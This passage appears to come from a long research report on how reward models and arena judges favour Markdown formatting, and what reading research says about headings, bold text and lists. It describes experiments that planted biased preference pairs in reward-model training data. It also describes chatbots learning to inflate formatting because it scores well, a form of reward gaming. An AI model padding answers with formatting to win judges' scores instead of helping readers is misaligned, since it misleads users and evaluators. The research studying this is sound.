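A judge given a rubric still decides how much weight each quality gets. Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's comparisons on individual attributes and calculated new weights from examples with known preferred answers. With six attributes, their method matched the preferred answers more often than a rubric did for three of four judges, and 0.07 percentage points less often for the fourth. In principle, developers could use the same approach to give formatting less weight, or none, but they would still have to decide how much it deserves.

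Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which a structured answer lost to a better unstructured one. The models then chose the structured answer 10 points less often, but their disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 test pairs, both changes could be due to chance. Still, before this training the models had favored structure about as much as people did, so reducing that preference was more likely to raise their disagreement with people than to lower it.

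## How a formatting preference passes into trained models

A reward model's format preference matters most when developers train a chatbot on its scores, because the chatbot learns to write whatever scores well. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for bold text and lists in a reward model's training data, trained chatbots with that reward model, and counted how often the chatbots used each format.

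### From preference data to reward model

Zhang and colleagues built 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 graded several answers to each prompt. The grades in each pair differed by more than one point. To get a baseline, they deleted the examples that contained the formatting under test. They then added a few pairs in which both answers had the same content but only one had that formatting, and always labelled the formatted one as better. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to score answers using this mixture. The table shows how often the reward models chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind.

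| Planted pairs | Approximate number | Bold chosen | Lists chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

(The numbers of pairs assume that the percentages refer to all 71,600 pairs.)

The rate of choosing lists rose by 20 points with about 100 pairs, and by only 8 more with the next 900. The rate for bold rose slowly at first and then jumped. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain, but the overall increases are much too large to be due to chance.

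A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained after deleting formatted pairs, and without planting any, chose bold 57.5% of the time. That is barely outside the range we would expect from a judge with no preference, and another of their reward models, also trained after deleting formatted pairs, chose bold 49.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 57.5% as a bias that survived the deletion, but there may have been no bias left.

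### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

A reward model learns from a pair by widening the gap between the two scores, and it adjusts most when its current prediction is poor. If $d$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the training loss is $-\ln \text{sigmoid}(d)$, and the strength of the push to increase $d$ is

$$1 - \text{sigmoid}(d).$$

The two answers in a planted pair have the same content, so the model starts by giving them nearly equal scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is therefore about 0.5 in magnitude, compared with only 0.1 for an ordinary pair that the model already ranks correctly with 90% confidence. Many differences between the answers could explain the label in an ordinary pair, but formatting is the only difference in a planted pair, so all 500 planted pairs train the model to score that formatting higher.

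The effect is stronger when the format is rare in the rest of the data. Suppose 5,000 ordinary pairs differ in bold text, and the bold answer wins half of them. If we add 500 planted pairs in which the bold answer always wins, bold wins 3,000 of 5,500, and the best-fitting credit for bold is $\ln(3000/2500)$, or about 0.18 in log-odds. If no ordinary pair contains bold, the bold answer wins all 500 pairs that differ in bold, and the model can keep lowering its loss by giving bold more credit until training ends.

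Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, while lists are about 20 times as common. A small group of annotators who like bold text could therefore strongly influence how a reward model treats it.

Ordinary data can produce the same result without planted pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without removing the formatted answers, it chose the version with bold in 89.0% of same-content pairs and the version with lists in 92.5%. The model may have learned part of this preference from real differences in quality, since the formatted answers in the dataset could also have been better.

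Structured answers also won more often in the training data of the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The researchers argue that reward models exaggerate such imbalances. Across the five features they studied, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. But people and reward models favoured structure about equally.

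### Why training enlarges the preference

Reinforcement learning usually looks for a chatbot $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$. The second term is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\eta$ sets its strength. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

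$$\pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\eta}.$$

If bold text adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to the reward, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains bold by $e^{b/\eta}$. With a bonus of 0.2 and $\eta = 0.1$, that factor is about 7.4. A chatbot that used bold in 5% of its answers would then use it in 28%. If developers trained again with this chatbot as the starting point, the share would rise to 74%.

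Real training usually stops short of the best solution, but the calculation shows how a small bonus can have a large effect when it applies to every prompt. The chatbot can already write bold text, which earns the bonus in a recipe as well as in a legal explanation. Gaining the same 0.2 through better content would require a different improvement for each prompt, and the chatbot may never produce that improvement during training. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that format is easier to manipulate than quality.

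### DPO, PPO and best-of-n sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of using a reward model:

- **Best-of-n sampling** has the chatbot write $n$ answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, without any further training.
- **Offline DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains the chatbot on a fixed set of pairs to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.
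- **Iterative DPO** repeats this in rounds, with the updated chatbot writing new answers for each round.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores the chatbot's new answers throughout training and changes the chatbot in small steps.

DPO's loss for a preferred answer $a^w$ and a rejected answer $a^l$ is

$$-\ln \text{sigmoid}\left(\eta \ln\frac{\pi(a^w \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w \mid x)} - \eta \ln\frac{\pi(a^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l \mid x)}\right).$$

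This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by how much more likely the chatbot has become to write that answer. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but here one scored five of the chatbot's answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair.

The main comparison used a reward model with planted preferences for bold and lists. The starting chatbot was a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned only on example answers, and it rarely used bold. Iterative DPO used three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, while offline DPO used all 60,000 at once.

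| Chatbot | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO and PPO increased bold text far more than offline DPO did. One round of iterative DPO with 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO with 60,000, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. In later rounds, the chatbot's answers contained more formatting, which gave the reward model more formatted answers to select. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the starting model in the drift penalty after each round, so the penalty no longer counted formatting the chatbot had already picked up.

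For lists, PPO ended only 2 points above offline DPO, a difference that could be due to chance. The runs also differed in their drift penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO. The weaker penalty may account for some of PPO's extra bold text.

Ordinary preference data can evidently lead to just as much formatting as deliberately planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared their chatbots with two that other teams had trained from the same starting model, using reward models built on more preference data. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The one trained with PPO used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

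AlpacaEval win rates rose along with the formatting, while maths and coding scores changed much less. GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval, had strongly preferred bold text in the same-content tests. The benchmark's length correction doesn't remove that advantage, so formatting may have produced some of the gain. But a chatbot can also become clearer or more helpful without getting better at maths, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

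The researchers tested best-of-n sampling on Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B, which already formatted heavily. With the same doubly biased reward model, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are fairly small because best-of-n only chooses among $n$ answers from the unchanged chatbot, so it can't add bold if none of them contains any.

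Both best-of-n and offline DPO increased formatting in this chat version, even with the baseline reward model, whose training data contained no formatted examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting those examples isn't enough. However, that reward model scored the list version higher in only 51.0% of pairs with the same content, so it had no measurable preference for lists themselves. It may have given higher scores to fuller or better-organised answers, which also tended to have lists. A chatbot can therefore come to use more formatting during training even if its reward model has no preference for format.

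### Scoring quality and format separately

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose gives the reward model two outputs, or "heads": a quality score $r^A$ and a format score $r^D$. It adapts ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality. Together, the two scores have to explain which answer won:

$$L_R = -\ln \text{sigmoid}\big(r^A_w + r^D_w - r^A_l - r^D_l\big),$$

where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one. This loss alone wouldn't keep formatting out of the quality score, because only the sum matters. A second loss therefore compares each score with $c$, the number of bold words or list items in each answer:

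$$L_C = |\rho(r^A, c)| - \rho(r^D, c).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The first term penalises any correlation between quality score and formatting, whether positive or negative, and the second encourages the format score to follow the formatting closely. Training minimises $L_R$ plus $\lambda_C L_C$, with $L_C$ calculated separately for preferred and rejected answers. The constant $\lambda_C$ sets how much the separation matters. Developers can then discard the format score and use only $r^A$. (Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated the model with $r^D$ alone, but this contradicts their own definitions and is probably a slip.)

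If no answer in a batch contains a format such as bold, every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. If only one or two answers contain it, the correlation depends almost entirely on those answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped pairs by whether they contained the format, and skipped the second loss for batches without any.

They tested the results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They removed test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.

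| Training | Bold chosen | Lists chosen | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads for bold, no grouping | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads for bold, with grouping | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two heads for bold and lists, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
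| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

With grouping, the two-head model lost nearly all of its preference for bold and kept its accuracy. Without grouping, accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 14 points. Doubling $\lambda_C$ from 0.1 to 0.2 made the ungrouped model's choices slightly more neutral (53.5% for bold) but lowered its reasoning accuracy from 81.0% to 77.6%. With grouping, the same change lowered it by only 1.3 points.

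Deleting every pair that contained formatting also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate in all four categories. It isn't clear whether accuracy fell because the dataset was smaller or because it lost certain kinds of prompt, such as requests for steps or options, which often lead to lists. Zhang and colleagues could have separated these two effects by also testing a random deletion of 57% of the pairs.

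The accuracy figures also come from a filtered benchmark that contains no pairs in which a list makes one answer easier to follow. The correction would matter most on those pairs, because a reward model that ignores lists may choose the worse answer. The correlation covers a whole batch, so a model that is neutral on average could still favor lists on some prompts and disfavor them on others.

Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model to rank eight existing chatbots, and the Llama-based ones mostly fell while GPT-4 and Claude models rose. They didn't use the reward model to train a new chatbot, so we don't know how much less formatting one would use.

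### Later remedies

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual training pairs that work in the opposite direction from planted pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. A reward model trained on the new pairs learns to prefer the better answer even when the other is more structured. The researchers also added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the new examples wouldn't change the training data too much.

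This worked well for features that people disliked. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vague answers and 17.1 points for jargon, with almost no change in average RewardBench accuracy. Disagreement rose for structure, and Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection. The method reduces a preference whether or not it is excessive, so a developer needs to measure what people want before adding such pairs.

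A newer approach has the reward model write down its reasons. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that lists the differences between two answers and labels each one "material" or "immaterial". It turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

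A larger model wrote the first training examples. When it drafted the criteria, it could see the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers themselves, so it couldn't invent a criterion to justify a favourite. The smaller reward model learned from 50,000 of these examples and then practised on another 5,000 comparisons with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the model picks the right winner and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{align}}$ measures how well the model's reasons match a reference list. If the list contains four reasons and the model matches one fully and another with a score of 0.8, $R_{\text{align}}$ is 1.8/4, or 0.45. A correct verdict based only on bullet points would score 0, because bullet points wouldn't match any reference reason. Extra reasons don't help, because the number counted is capped at the number in the reference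 list.

The larger of the two RightDiff models scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, which is designed to measure whether style sways reward models. ArmoRM, the reward model that almost always chose bold text in the earlier same-content test, scored higher on RewardBench (90.4%) but only 67.7% on RM-Bench. These scores are consistent with RightDiff being less sensitive to style than ArmoRM, but neither benchmark isolates the effect of Markdown. The commercial judges compared, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024.

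RightDiff depends heavily on its definition of a material difference, which covers facts, reasoning and explicit instructions but not ease of reading. In the disk-space answer, the code block that makes the command easy to copy would probably count as immaterial because the user didn't ask for it. The training data also leave out examples where the larger model's verdict differed from the human label. If people chose an answer for its layout, the larger model's verdict would often have differed from theirs, so those votes are likely to be missing.

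Researchers could test whether users would miss the formatting by training copies of one chatbot with different reward models and letting people vote on them. LMArena ran this kind of experiment for *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, training Llama 3.1 8B by DPO with nine reward models and collecting 12,190 votes on the results. Repeating it with one ordinary and one format-neutral reward model would test how the remedies affect people's response to the finished chatbot, which is what matters to developers.

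### Formatting in released chatbots

Companies have a commercial reason to train for voters' preferences. According to LMArena (2026), OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that commercial developers get much more arena data than open-source developers, and that this lets them overfit to the arena. Meta, for example, tuned its arena version of Llama 4 Maverick for votes.

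None of this establishes how much Markdown these companies' training added. The best clue in the experiments above is the difference between the two versions of Llama 3 8B. Meta's chat version, which had gone through preference training, used bold in about 43% of its answers, while the version trained only on example answers used it in 0.4%. Some of that difference may come from the example answers, since Meta's version learned from a different set that may have contained more bold.

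The trend over time is even less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that all the top models on AlpacaEval in 2024 made heavy use of bold text and lists, but this covers only one point in time. Arena remarked in 2025 that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, but that concerns tone, not Markdown. Some later models seem to format less. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often left out Markdown when Scale AI tested them, and GPT-5.3 rose on Compar:IA when the ranking controlled for formatting, which suggests that it formatted less than its rivals.

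To measure a trend in formatting, someone would have to give the same prompts to successive models from each company and count the headers, list items and bold passages. Nobody appears to have published such counts. Counts from arena battles are a poor substitute because users' prompts also change over time. More coding questions, for example, would bring more code blocks even if the models stayed the same.

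### AutoEval: a reward model that votes

Arena now uses a reward model in its own rankings. Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes a system that estimates a new model's score in under an hour, before enough people have voted. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough human votes arrive.

The reward model learned from millions of votes and gives each answer a single score. To rate a new chatbot, Arena takes real battles, replaces one of the two answers with the new chatbot's answer to the same prompt, and has the reward model score both. The sigmoid of the difference becomes a fractional vote, so a new answer that scores 0.6 higher gets about 65% of a win. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on other models to calculate the new chatbot's score.

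Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The AutoEval and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points, and in every pair whose scores differed by more than 15.

Arena doesn't mention style or formatting in its account of AutoEval, but it says that the last step follows "the exact same Arena ranking methodology". Since the text leaderboard uses style control by default, AutoEval's text scores probably get the same adjustment. The regression that Li and colleagues introduced allows this, because it works with fractional votes as well as whole ones. For image generation and web development, Arena publishes only one ranking, so AutoEval's scores there may not be adjusted for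 style.

AutoEval could favour heavily formatted models even with style control. The reward model has to learn voters' format preferences to predict their votes well, and it might exaggerate them. Style control would then remove too little, because the style coefficients come mostly from human votes. Suppose the coefficient for bold text is 0.06 for voters and 0.12 for the reward model. If the regression subtracts 0.06, a new model whose answers have one standard deviation more bold text than its opponents' keeps an undeserved advantage of 0.06, or about 10 points.

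A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule this out, because individual models can still move many places in the ranking, as they did on Compar:IA. Arena could check by subtracting each model's human score from its AutoEval score and seeing whether the difference grows with the amount of formatting.

The check would be especially useful if developers use AutoEval to choose between versions of a model. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation with human voters. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole chatbots instead of single answers. If the reward model overvalues bold text, the shortlist will tend to contain the versions that use the most bold text.

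## What reading research finds about headings, lists and bold text

Training chatbots to use more headings, lists and bold text would do no harm if the extra formatting helped people read. Votes and same-content tests don't show whether it does, because they record only which answer a person or AI judge preferred. Psychologists and web designers have measured the effect on readers more directly, although mostly with lessons and web pages.

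Formatting can help a reader in one way without helping in another. In the disk-space answer, it might help someone find the free-space column, remember the command a week later, or understand how the three columns relate. It might also only make them like the answer more.

### Signalling theory and its evidence

Signalling means using cues to point out important material or show its structure without adding new content. The cues can include headings, bold words, arrows on a diagram or a change of tone in a recorded lecture. Zilinskas and colleagues linked signalling to voters' preference for bold text.

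In theory, signals help because people can process only a limited amount of information at once. Someone reading an unmarked page has to work out which parts matter and how they fit together while also trying to understand them. Good signals lead the reader to look longer at the important parts and reduce the effort of working out the structure, which leaves more capacity to remember and connect the ideas. A badly placed signal should make reading harder by drawing attention to something unimportant.

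Schneider, Beege and colleagues tested these predictions in *A meta-analysis of how signaling affects learning with media* (2018), which combines 103 studies with 12,201 participants. The average effects below come from Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German review of the meta-analysis written for teachers. Each effect is a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations:

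$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean with signals} - \text{mean without signals}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}.$$

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points.

| Outcome | Average effect of signals |
|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the signalled parts | 0.39 longer |
| Mental load | 0.25 lower |
| Retention (recalling the material) | 0.53 better |
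| Transfer (applying it to new tasks) | 0.33 better |
| Motivation | 0.13 higher |
| Total study time | 0.30 longer |

Of these, transfer is the closest to understanding how ideas connect. In *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, Mayer (2023) gives the example of students who learn how a tyre pump works and then answer troubleshooting questions about it.

The results fit every step of the theory, and the effects on learning are moderate. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen learner who had signals would outscore one without them about 65% of the time on retention and 59% on transfer.

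The increase in study time can't be the main reason signals help people learn, even though people who study longer usually learn more. When the lesson set the pace, so that learners couldn't take extra time, signals still improved retention by 0.57, about the same as the 0.53 in lessons where learners set their own pace. The increase does mean that signals don't necessarily help people finish sooner.

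Individual experiments can differ from the average. Clearing House Unterricht describes one in which 74 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied electric circuits, either in black and white or with colours for voltage, current and resistance. The pupils without colour took longer, reported more mental load and did worse on the final test, even though everyone took it in black and white. *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (2020) cites other experiments in which signals didn't improve learning.

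Some cues may work better than others partly because they reduce mental load more. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues*, found that retention and transfer improved more in studies where cues reduced mental load more. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across studies whose lessons and tests also differed in other ways.

### How far lessons resemble chatbot answers

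Many of the studies have little to do with Markdown. Of the 139 comparisons that measured retention, 70 tested signals in pictures, 66 tested signals in text and three tested a mixture. The table shows the results for some of these signals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Signal | Comparisons (retention / transfer) | Retention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, bold words and similar aids in text | 57 / 9 | 0.71* | 0.35* |
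| Pointers from text to a picture | 5 / 2 | 0.38 | 0.27* |
| Colour in pictures | 18 / 16 | 0.44* | 0.39* |
| Arrows or animated guides in pictures | 19 / 12 | 0.33* | 0.21 |
| Spotlights on part of a picture | 7 / 7 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Flashing parts of a picture | 3 / 3 | −0.56 | −0.47 |

(The review prints the same overall effects for text and for pictures, 0.68 and 0.48. This is probably a misprint, because its own discussion puts the retention effect lower for pictures. A simple average of the separate picture results, weighted by the number of comparisons, gives about 0.40 for retention.)

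Headings and bold words improved retention more than the average signal did, and 57 comparisons are substantial evidence for that. The evidence on transfer comes from only nine comparisons. Researchers rarely measured transfer before 2000, and the average effect in those early studies was 0.06, compared with 0.37 in later ones. We can therefore be more confident that Markdown-like signals help people remember a text than that they help people understand it.

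Even these experiments differ from ordinary chatbot use. Their participants were studying for a test, whereas somebody who asks how to check disk space may only want to run the command. For that person, remembering the command is helpful but unnecessary, and having to study the answer for longer is a drawback.

The choice of what to mark also matters. If a researcher marks the sentences that the test will cover, the test measures memory for those sentences, not for the whole text. The user's question may help a chatbot choose what to put in bold, but the words it chooses may not be the ones the user needs.

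Most participants were students. The average effect was 0.60 in the 108 retention comparisons with university students. It was 0.34 for secondary-school pupils and 0.19 for primary-school children, though the effect for primary-school children was not statistically significant. Schneider and colleagues didn't find a significant difference between age groups, but the evidence is strongest for educated adults, who are also common among arena users.

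Schneider and colleagues found that signals had a retention effect of 0.42 for learners with low prior knowledge and 0.67 for those with high prior knowledge, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Richter, in *Data for meta-analysis*, describes 27 studies of a narrower kind of signal, which links text to part of a picture. These signals mainly helped people with little prior knowledge, perhaps because experts can already match the words to the picture. Chatbot answers in plain Markdown contain no pictures, so Schneider and colleagues' broader result is the better guide.

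The absence of a beginner effect also weakens the idea that bold text matters less in longer conversations because voters know more about the models by then. Zilinskas and colleagues, who suggested this idea, acknowledge that it isn't a prediction of signalling research, because the closest factor researchers have tested is prior knowledge of the subject.

### Headings and outlines

The retention effect of 0.71 covers headings and bold words together, so it can't show how much either contributes. Research on outlines offers some separate evidence on headings, because an outline is much like a text's headings gathered in one place.

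Ponce, Mayer and Méndez (2023), in *Effects of learner-generated outlining and instructor-provided outlining on learning from text*, combined the results of experiments in which students either wrote an outline while reading, received one from an instructor or had none. Writing an outline improved both memory and comprehension, with an effect size of 0.59 for each. An instructor's outline helped memory just as much but comprehension only about half as much.

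A likely reason is that students who write an outline have to work out how the parts of a text relate. When a chatbot supplies the headings, readers don't have to do that work. They can still benefit, but they may remember the list of topics better than they understand how the topics connect.

Headings also affect which parts of a page people look at. *How people read on the web* (Nielsen, Norman and colleagues, 2023) draws on three eye-tracking studies with more than 500 participants over 13 years. In one well-known pattern, the F-shape, people read the text at the top and left of a page and leave much of the lower right unread. This pattern is most likely on pages without basic formatting such as subheadings or bulleted lists, according to *Text scanning patterns* (University of St Andrews, 2020), a summary of the same group's research.

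On pages with headings, some people scan in a "layer-cake" pattern, moving from one heading to the next and skipping the text between them. This helps them quickly find one section of a long answer. But if a chatbot explains how to delete old files and puts a warning about backups in the text under "Step 3", a reader who scans this way could miss it. A heading such as "Back up first" would reduce that risk.

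Eye tracking alone can't show whether a reader who skips a paragraph has already found what they needed or has missed it. To find out, researchers have to ask the reader about the content.

### Bold text and the cost of marking too much

Highlighting is the closest parallel to bold text in chatbot answers. In experiments from 36 articles published between 1938 and 2019, students who read a text with the important passages already highlighted did better than students who read it unmarked. The average gain was 0.44 standard deviations on both memory and comprehension tests. School and college students both benefited.

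Students who did their own highlighting gained less (0.36 for memory and 0.20 for comprehension), and the comprehension gain wasn't reliable. This may be because people often can't tell what is important on a first reading, whereas an instructor can. A chatbot's bold text should therefore help to the extent that the model selects important text as well as an instructor would.

Highlighting improved memory and comprehension equally, whereas supplied outlines helped comprehension less than memory. This may be partly because highlighting leaves the full text and its explanations in view. The experiments also used different texts and tests, so we shouldn't read much into the difference.

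Marking more of the text should eventually stop helping, because bold words work by standing out from the words around them. A simple model of searching for a fact shows where this happens. Suppose an answer has $N$ words, a share $f$ of them is bold, and the fact is in the bold part with probability $p$. A reader who checks the bold words first, and the rest only if necessary, will on average read halfway through the part that contains the fact. The expected number of words read is

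$$p\,\frac{fN}{2} + (1-p)\left(fN + \frac{(1-f)N}{2}\right) = \frac{N}{2}\,(1+f-p).$$

Without bold text, the reader would read $N/2$ words on average. Bold text therefore saves time only if $p > f$, that is, if the bold words contain the fact more often than their share of the text would suggest.

If 5% of the words are bold and they contain the fact the reader wants 60% of the time, the search is 55% shorter. If half the words are bold and they contain it 80% of the time, the search is only 30% shorter. If a model chose its bold words at random, the chance that they contained the fact would equal their share of the text, and the reader would save nothing.

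The median answer on Compar:IA has roughly 480 words. At 240 words per minute, searching it without bold text would take about a minute. The first pattern of bold text would save 33 seconds and the second would save 18. Real savings would be smaller, because jumping between bold words takes time and some bold words make no sense without the sentence around them.

A count of bold passages, such as the one in style control, is related to $f$ but contains no information about $p$. Two answers that each have ten bold passages get the same value, even if one bolds the key facts and the other bolds the first word of each bullet.

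### Lists and web pages

The best-known evidence for lists comes from web design. In *How Users Read on the Web*, Nielsen (1997) describes an experiment in which he and John Morkes tested five versions of a website about Nebraska. All five had the same navigation, and users did the same tasks with each.

| Version | Change from the original promotional text | Gain in usability |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | About half as many words | 58% |
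| Scannable | Same text in a layout that is easier to scan | 47% |
| Objective | Neutral wording instead of boasts | 27% |
| Combined | All three changes | 124% |

Nielsen's scannable version comes closest to changing the formatting without changing the content. In his sample paragraph, the original names six tourist attractions in one long sentence, each followed by its number of visitors. The scannable version keeps every word and number but gives each attraction its own bullet.

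This is nearly an ideal case for a list, because the items are parallel and a user may want only one of them. The result doesn't apply to an argument, where each point depends on the one before and a list can lose the words that connect them. Nielsen's advice on scannable text also includes highlighted keywords and subheadings, so bullets may not account for the whole 47%.

Usability here is a combined score. According to Wylie Communications' *Increases understanding, memory, satisfaction* (2023), it included users' errors, their memory of the site, their satisfaction and the time they took to find facts, such as the date Nebraska became a state. Nielsen also mentions a measure of how well they grasped the site's structure. None of these measures tests whether users understood how ideas in the text were connected.

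A combined score can also hide which measures improved. If it averaged five measures that each stood at 100 for the original site, a score of 147 could mean that every measure rose by 47%, or that one rose to 335 and the others didn't change. Designers would need to know which, since people may like a site more without finding facts faster on it.

Nielsen's account gives neither the number of users nor any significance tests, so we can't tell how much of the 47% could be due to chance.

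The 124% gain is even weaker evidence for formatting, because the combined version's text was also shorter and more neutral. The three separate gains add up to 132%, and layout accounts for about a third of that. In the sample paragraphs, the concise and combined versions also omit the visitor numbers. This makes the remaining information faster to find, but users can no longer find out how many people visited Fort Robinson.

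In *Applying writing guidelines to Web pages*, Morkes and Nielsen (1998) rewrote existing web content to make it concise, easy to scan and objective. According to the abstract in MERLOT's *Web Writing*, the rewritten site scored 159% higher in usability than the original, with better task times, fewer errors, better memory and higher satisfaction. The improvement on several measures is encouraging, but because the rewrite combined these changes, this study, like the earlier one, can't show what a list would have done on its own.

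Readers may also have less need to scan in a chat. Nielsen found that 79% of his test users always scanned a new web page, and only 16% read it word by word. A web page serves visitors with many different questions, so most of it is irrelevant to any one visitor. A chatbot answers one person's question, so a good answer should contain less to skip.

*No Effect of Writing Advice on Reading Comprehension* (Balling, 2018) tracked the eye movements of 27 students as they read four authentic texts. It found that following common writing advice, such as using active verbs instead of passive ones, made no difference to comprehension. The sample was small enough to miss a modest benefit, and the study tested wording rather than layout. But advice to break prose into bullets needs the same kind of test, because making a text look easier doesn't guarantee that people understand it better.

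### Whether judges reward the formatting that helps

The strongest evidence is for using headings and bold text in answers that people want to remember. Some evidence supports using lists for parallel facts that people want to look up, but it comes from websites where other things changed too. Headings and bold text may also help people understand a text, though this is less certain, and there is little evidence on whether lists do.

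Voters' preferences partly match the reading research, since bold text did well in explanations and summaries on Compar:IA. At least some of that preference could reflect a real benefit to readers.

The match is poorer for mathematics. In the meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, signals in maths lessons had effects of 0.08 on retention and −0.03 on transfer, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest this may be because maths lessons contain little text and very abstract material. Yet two of Soumik's AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the Markdown version every time for maths and reasoning.

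This makes maths a good place to look for format bias, but it doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. The meta-analysis included only nine maths comparisons, and Soumik used ten questions. Markdown can also separate the steps of a calculation, which helps in a different way from colouring part of a diagram.

Web-writing advice and arena votes differ more clearly on length. Nielsen advised web writers to use at most half the usual number of words, and his concise version gained more than his scannable one. Arena voters tend to favour longer answers, so a chatbot trained on their votes may learn to use the headings and lists that web designers recommend, but in much longer answers. Some of the extra length may be useful, though, since the steps in an explanation are harder to cut than the boasts on a tourism page.

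It is harder to tell whether judges favour the right amount of formatting. Style control gives every additional standard deviation of bold text the same effect, so it can't show whether more bold text puts voters off beyond some point. The same-content tests don't show this either, because they compared two versions of an answer rather than several with increasing amounts of formatting.

How much people like a format is also an unreliable guide to how much they learn from it. In the signalling studies, the average effect on motivation was 0.13, about a quarter of the effect on retention. Nielsen reports that high-quality graphics and links to other sites can make a website seem more credible, which helps readers only if the site deserves their trust. A voter could therefore undervalue formatting that helps them remember an answer, or give too much weight to formatting that makes it look reliable.

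An experiment could measure the benefit by giving people the same chatbot answer in plain prose, with a few bold phrases, or with bold text throughout. Researchers would time how quickly people found a fact, test their memory and understanding, and then ask which version they preferred. They would need about 31 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.71, the average for headings and bold words on retention, and about 128 per version for the transfer effect of 0.35. An experiment large enough to detect a benefit to memory could therefore easily miss a benefit to understanding.

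## When structured layout hides weak reasoning

Headings, bold text and lists can help people find and remember facts, but an argument also depends on how its facts relate. In prose, writers show those relations with words such as "because", "unless" and "therefore". They often drop these words when they turn a paragraph into bullets, which makes it harder to see whether the conclusion follows.

### What disappears from a bulleted argument

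Suppose the person who checked their disk space finds that the disk is nearly full and asks what to delete. A model might answer in prose:

> Delete the old log files, because no running program needs them. But your server crashed yesterday and the logs may show why, so copy them to another drive first unless you already know the cause. If you still have less than 10 GB free, clear the package cache too.

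It could also put these points in a list:

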